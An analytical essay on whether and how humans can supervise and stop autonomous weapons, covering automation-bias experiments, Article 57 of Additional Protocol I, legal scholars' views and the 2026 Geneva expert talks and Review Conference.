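Telling people how uncertain a machine is measurably affects some of them. Cadets changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. The comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the two. But the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the cadets' extra trust was unwarranted. Showing uncertainty can help only if the uncertainty shown is accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that oversimplified or demanding explanations could also increase misplaced trust, and that designs worked best when they made people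 check the answer for themselves.

An army could also insert test cases, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. The officer would sometimes see a made-up contact with the wrong label, and the system would record whether she objected. This would make errors less rare, and Wolfe's results suggest that people overlook fewer targets when targets are common. It would also show how often she notices and objects to errors. If she catches 40 out of 50 test errors, her true rate is probably between about 70 and 90 per cent, whereas it might take years to learn this from real mistakes. However, she might assume that a real helicopter is another test. The system would also need a reliable way to keep test contacts from reaching the gun and to stop sending them during an attack.

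Rotating the people on watch every half-hour would address the decline that Mackworth found, because each person would be replaced at about the point when attention begins to fade. But each newcomer has to learn the situation. If this takes two minutes and the shifts don't overlap, the person on duty is still learning it for one-fifteenth of the time. Rotation helps less when an officer waits for alerts, because she isn't watching continuously.

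Giving each officer fewer weapons has mixed effects as well. With ten guns instead of forty, she has more time for each alert, and two guns are less likely to need her at once. She can also learn how each gun normally behaves. But she will see only about a quarter as many real errors, which makes each one easier to overlook. Smaller workloads and inserted tests would therefore work better together than either alone.

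### Compared with whom?

Defenders of automation can object that these experiments set an unfair standard, because tired, frightened people also make mistakes without a machine's help. Kahn and colleagues point to the crew of the USS Vincennes, who overrode a system that was right. On this view, the question is whether an officer does better with an alert than without one, not whether she catches every error.

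The experiment in *Automation* partly supports the objection, since people with the aid were right more often overall. But whether the aid is worth having depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. Suppose the 50 events were contacts approaching a base, and the aid failed on six friendly aircraft but worked on 44 enemy drones. The aid would prevent between four and five missed drones and cause about two more attacks on friendly aircraft. It would be worth having only if hitting a friendly aircraft was less than about 2.3 times as bad as missing a drone. Most commanders would surely consider it worse than that, although they could reasonably want an aid that failed less often.

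An unaided person is also not always a real alternative. Nobody can shoot down mortar rounds by hand, so the choice at the base is between an automatic gun with an officer, an automatic gun without one, and no gun. For a weapon that hunts vehicles in a town, though, an army could have people find and choose the targets instead. The unaided participants' 97 per cent accuracy is more relevant there, because the army would be giving up that skill. But those participants weren't under fire, and neither were the students, cadets and drone operators in the other experiments. Stress could make an unaided person less accurate, or make a supervisor defer more to the machine, and we can't tell from these studies which effect is larger.

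### Approving what nobody understands

A newer criticism is that approval may mean little even when the supervisor is alert and careful. In *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War is an Illusion*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Maoz (2026) argues that we are using AI without really understanding how it works inside. Suppose software recommends attacking a lorry, and the officer sees soldiers loading it and approves. In fact the software chose the lorry because of the colour of its canvas, and next week it will recommend a bus with a roof of the same colour. Each correct recommendation she approves makes her more confident in the software but teaches her nothing about the rule it follows.

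An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that people who slow down a fast AI system will start to bundle decisions together, defer too readily to its recommendations or change its settings without permission, leaving only an illusion of human control. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), which discusses the American campaign against Iran, disagrees. It argues that human judgement is still central to choosing targets and that it is a misunderstanding to think AI has removed people from the loop. Neither article measures how often supervisors catch mistakes.

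Maoz's criticism applies more to some weapons than to others. An officer who can see a helicopter doesn't need to know why the gun classified it as a drone to stop the attack. Commanders also act on scouts' reports without knowing how the scouts' brains work, although they can question a scout and have a fair idea of how people go wrong. The rules of a Phalanx are simple enough for its crew to learn. The criticism is much stronger when software has combined thousands of pictures and intercepted messages into one recommendation and the officer has no other evidence to compare it with.

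## Must a human be able to stop an attack under way?

Even if the officer notices a mistake in time and judges it correctly, she still needs a control that stops the attack. States disagree about whether the law requires an army to give her one. The dispute is mainly about Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

### The duty to cancel or suspend

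Article 57 requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and must take feasible precautions to protect civilians when they choose their weapons and methods. Forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't a military one or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

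The protocol counts violence in defence as an attack, so the duty covers a gun that protects a base. But the duty doesn't protect an army's own aircraft, and Article 57 wasn't written for cases like the shooting down of the Tornado and the F/A-18 in 2003. To raise the legal question, the helicopter approaching the base in the example should therefore be an air ambulance from a civilian hospital.

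The United States, Israel and Turkey haven't joined the protocol. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists a similar duty among the rules that bind every state, but there the duty is to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack.

Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, but it doesn't specify who must cancel an attack. That duty would most obviously fall on the person carrying out the attack, such as a pilot who finds a school where he expected a barracks, but with an autonomous gun there is no one in the pilot's position.

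### To whom must it become apparent?

On a narrow reading, the duty to stop an attack arises only when a person realises that something is wrong. An officer beside the gun who sees the markings on the air ambulance must stop the attack, but an officer filling in a maintenance form has no such duty, because nothing has become apparent to her. An army could therefore reduce its obligations by supervising its weapons less closely.

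The duty of constant care makes this reading hard to accept. At the final session of the Group of Governmental Experts (31 August to 4 September 2026), Norway cited this duty in objecting to a draft sentence that seemed to treat an assessment before activation as enough. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway said that such an assessment can be enough in some cases, but that constant care requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

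A broader reading depends on what a reasonable commander would have realised from the information available. At the same session, Ukraine cited the "reasonable military commander" standard from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, though it was discussing how people anticipate the effects of an attack. If the same standard applies to cancelling an attack, an officer can't avoid the duty by leaving an alert unread. The standard helps less when the software makes an error with high confidence and raises no alert, because the officer then has no information to act on. Any fault would lie with the people who decided that she could rely on alerts.

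Finland suggested that the weapon itself could stop some attacks, since software on board can abort an attack at any point, even when no operator can. This could save lives if, for example, a missile's camera detected a bus after the operator had lost contact and the missile turned away. But legal duties fall on people, so the software would count as a precaution that people have taken, and it would offer poor protection against its own mistakes.

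Under close visual supervision, the duty is fairly easy to apply because the person who sees the air ambulance can usually reach a control. On a warship, a lookout may notice the mistake while only the operator inside the hull can stop the attack, so constant care would include giving them a quick way to talk.

A remote supervisor may recognise the air ambulance but be unable to stop the attack, because a jammer can block her command while the video still reaches her. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack extends only to people who have the authority and practical possibility to do so. This is fair to the supervisor, who isn't at fault if she can't stop the attack. But if the law required nothing more, an army could escape the duty by buying weapons that nobody can stop.

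The duty to take precautions in choosing weapons closes part of this gap. If an army has two equally effective weapons for a task but can abort an attack with only one of them, it would need a good reason to use the other. Jamming might be one, because a weapon that depends on a communications link may not work at all.

For supervision through alerts, the answer depends on the kind of alert. An officer who receives an approval request is deciding on the attack, so she has the more demanding duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. With a veto window, somebody has to realise that the target is unlawful before the countdown ends. If nobody answers, the gun fires, and on the narrow reading nobody had a duty to stop it. With an exception alert, the question arises only for attacks that the software flags.

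Whether the duty to cancel still applies after a notification depends on what counts as one attack. If each burst is a separate attack, it is already over when the officer reads the notification. If the whole night's operation is one attack, the first mistaken burst may make it apparent that the rest is likely to harm civilians, in which case she must suspend it. On either view, the duty of constant care suggests that she should not leave the gun running unchanged once she knows it has just fired on an air ambulance.

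### Enough information and enough influence

The legal scholar Tim McFarland argues in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* that international humanitarian law sets no fixed level of human intervention. By intervention he means directly handling a weapon, such as assessing a target, aiming and pulling the trigger. He separates this from the wider ways states control force, including weapon reviews, training, rules of engagement and target vetting. Treaties hardly mention how people should operate weapons, so he infers the limit from the duties people already have.

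He argues that the law places its duties on people, who must remain able to fulfil them when they use an autonomous weapon. To do so, they need enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings, and enough influence over the weapon to respond when circumstances change. In his view, people who have both meet the law's requirements, however little they do by hand.

McFarland proposes using risk management to decide how much supervision is enough. A soldier complies with the law by operating a rifle properly, but the user of an autonomous weapon also has to watch for developments that would make a violation unacceptably likely, and respond to them. McFarland names some risks peculiar to these weapons: complex software may behave unexpectedly, automation tends to fail in situations its developers didn't plan for, and a failure may continue if nobody can intervene.

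JURIST's commentary accurately places McFarland among the more permissive writers and quotes him as finding no rule that necessarily forbids relying on machines to some degree. But it omits that his test would rule out supervision through alerts wherever the alerts leave out information the officer needs or arrive too late for her to affect the outcome.

Before a mission, when nobody knows which attack will go wrong, an army can use risk management to decide how good its alerts and switches need to be. But risk management doesn't excuse an officer who lets an attack continue when she knows it is wrong. If she sees the gun lock on to an air ambulance, she can't justify letting it fire because it is right 999 times in 1,000.

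McFarland also does not say who decides what level of risk is unacceptable, so two armies could apply his test to the same gun in good faith and reach different conclusions.

### Missiles, shells and mines

McFarland's best evidence is that armed forces already lawfully use missiles that nobody can steer in flight and mines that may lie unwatched for a long time. Finland made a similar point in Geneva, saying that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack.

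The comparison with missiles fits some autonomous weapons better than others. A gunner who fires a shell at a known target has just decided on the attack, and little can change before the shell lands. But a weapon that searches for its own target may become impossible to stop before anybody knows what it will hit.

Time matters too. Suppose that in any minute there is a 0.1 per cent chance that something happens at the target which makes an attack unlawful, such as a bus parking there for the afternoon. The chance that this has happened after n minutes is

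1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 0.1 per cent for a missile that flies for one minute, but about 11 per cent for a weapon that strikes after two hours. If an operator checks the scene every ten minutes and can abort, the chance that an undetected bus is there at the moment of the strike is at most about 1 per cent. The figures are invented, and a bus that drives off again would lower them. Still, they show why the law could tolerate a missile that nobody can recall and yet require a way to recall a loitering munition. On McFarland's approach, the munition needs more intervention because more can go wrong.

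Mines are a worse precedent than missiles because states found them dangerous enough to write special rules for them. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel mines for states that have joined it. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place, generally allows long-lived anti-personnel mines only in marked and protected areas that soldiers monitor.

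An older rule, in one of the Hague Conventions of 1907, requires a floating contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. The rule doesn't require anyone to be able to switch the mine off, which suggests that a time limit can sometimes take the place of a supervisor. During the 2026 talks, Ukraine defended the draft's list of control measures by citing parallels that go back to the 1907 conventions.

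### The ICRC's position

The ICRC appears to require more than McFarland does. The ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General called for "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation" in a joint statement quoted by JURIST. Taken literally, this applies to every autonomous weapon, however low the risk.

In Geneva the ICRC described its position in terms closer to McFarland's. It told the experts that the law doesn't necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself, but that people must control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It also said that all the measures in the draft were necessary, though their details would vary, and that some require only that a user *can* do something.

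The ICRC's 2026 publications differ in emphasis. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, from June, proposes limits on targets, area, duration, situations and scale, but doesn't mention intervention or deactivation. In its August working paper, the ICRC insisted that states keep the draft's detailed measures on human judgement and control, which included deactivation. The June leaflet therefore probably omits deactivation for brevity.

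The two positions would conflict over, for example, an anti-ship missile with no radio link that spends ten minutes searching an empty stretch of ocean for enemy warships. McFarland could accept it if the risk to anyone else was low enough. The ICRC's call for timely intervention would rule it out, though its call for timely deactivation might not, if a missile that shuts itself down after ten minutes counts as deactivated in time. An alert would be useless because nobody could respond to it.

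### What the experts adopted

In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair of the group of experts describes the report the group had adopted the week before, on 4 September 2026. The report requires control and human judgement, specifies how people exercise them and lists relevant measures. It also requires that people be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

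His summary doesn't mention a duty to supervise a weapon continuously, a power to intervene in a particular attack or a requirement of deactivation. It condenses a longer text, so the omission doesn't prove that states removed deactivation. The ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon was still in the draft on 1 September, when Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep it.

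Hours before the adoption, Turkey stated that control and human judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control at every phase, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting. It added that a weapon may still act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised. Turkey's reading doesn't bind other states, but Norway, Pakistan, China and the ICRC also accepted during the talks that control need not be constant and direct. The adopted text is therefore very unlikely to prohibit supervision through alerts as such.

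### What states weakened

Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. It didn't name the delegations, but the earlier debates show who objected to what.

| Provision in the draft | Who wanted it weaker, or objected | What is known of its fate |
|---|---|---|
| "Human judgement and control" as a single concept | Israel, because it might suggest ongoing control of the weapon; Britain also preferred "control and human judgement" | The final text uses the reversed order |
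| A limit on the number of engagements | Denmark welcomed its removal; Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it back | The chair dropped it from his revised draft |
| No change to the mission parameters without a human | Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law; China feared a need for constant control | A clause on mission parameters was still in the text on the last day |
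| The ability to deactivate the weapon | China wanted developers to build it in "as needed" | In the draft on 1 September; absent from the chair's summary |
| The measures as obligations | Israel and Canada saw them as options that depend on the context | The chair's revision made them neither clearly mandatory nor clearly optional |

The limit on engagements would have helped supervision. Norway explained that a weapon could carry out a set number of attacks and then need new authorisation. If the base's gun had to stop after every five engagements, the officer would have to check it regularly even if no alert sounded. However, a large attack could use up the five engagements within seconds.

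China's proposal on deactivation would have changed more than its wording suggests. The earlier draft was about whether people can deactivate a weapon in use. China's version would have let a developer leave the function out of a small drone if they judged it unnecessary. China's reason was that some small weapons shut down by themselves when they lose contact.

### The dispute over keeping the capacity to act

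The group came closest to a general power to intervene with an Irish proposal, which would have required people to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Under this proposal, an officer who decided at any point that an attack was unlawful would need some way to act on that decision.

Singapore objected that this seemed to impose constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. Its example was air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, when a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. Finland wanted to delete the phrase because of the point of no return, and Israel had serious concerns about the whole proposal. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026) reports that the United States had already refused to accept "human control" in March and had suggested "good faith human judgement and care"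 instead.

Norway replied to Singapore that the phrase meant that whenever the law requires a person to make a judgement, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon at that time, not that control must be constant. On this reading, Singapore's air-defence gun might meet the requirement. It needs no control for the last four seconds if nobody can form a new judgement in that time, but the officer must still be able to close a sector or stop the gun between attacks. The loitering munition over a town would need a working abort command for nearly all of its two hours.

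Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. If the law requires only care, a commander who has prepared diligently has done his duty, even if the weapon then attacks an air ambulance and nobody can stop it. This distinction is the main legal difference between relying on decisions before activation and insisting on control afterwards. Article 57 contains both ideas, because it requires constant care and also imposes a duty to cancel attacks in some circumstances, which requires the capacity to do so.

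### The criticism from July

In July 2026 the lawyer Elliot Winter argued in JURIST that the group's approach left out intervention. He was discussing the chair's April summary, which covered a responsible chain of command, effects that people can anticipate, mission parameters that the weapon can't significantly change, a defined area and timely deactivation. He asked how far the operator should still be able to intervene if an army meets all of these conditions.

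His criticism was slightly too strong in July, because timely deactivation is one form of intervention. But under the April list, the officer had no power to cancel one attack and let the others continue.

Going by the chair's account, the September text did little to answer him. It specifies how people exercise control, but the account mentions no power over individual attacks and no minimum time to use it. The removal of predictability and reliability also makes the gap more serious, because an officer has more need to intervene when she can't predict the weapon's behaviour.

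Winter himself proposes keeping weapons under direct human control and open to intervention throughout, which he calls the safest option. Most autonomous weapons would then no longer be autonomous, and the proposal leaves open Singapore's question about attacks that last seconds. Other formulas in his article are easier to apply. For example, an army could test a requirement of sufficient time for intervention against measured response times.

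### The Review Conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters, that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

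The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) cites an Associated Press report that states will work towards a possible accord by 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing Swiss public radio and television, reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" in the mandate because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate".

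The experts' group can recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted that the conference hadn't agreed to negotiate one immediately. Anews reports that the ICRC reminded states of a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that human control matters but that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. The convention works by consensus, so Russia or any of the other 127 parties can block a rule that requires a human to be able to stop an attack.
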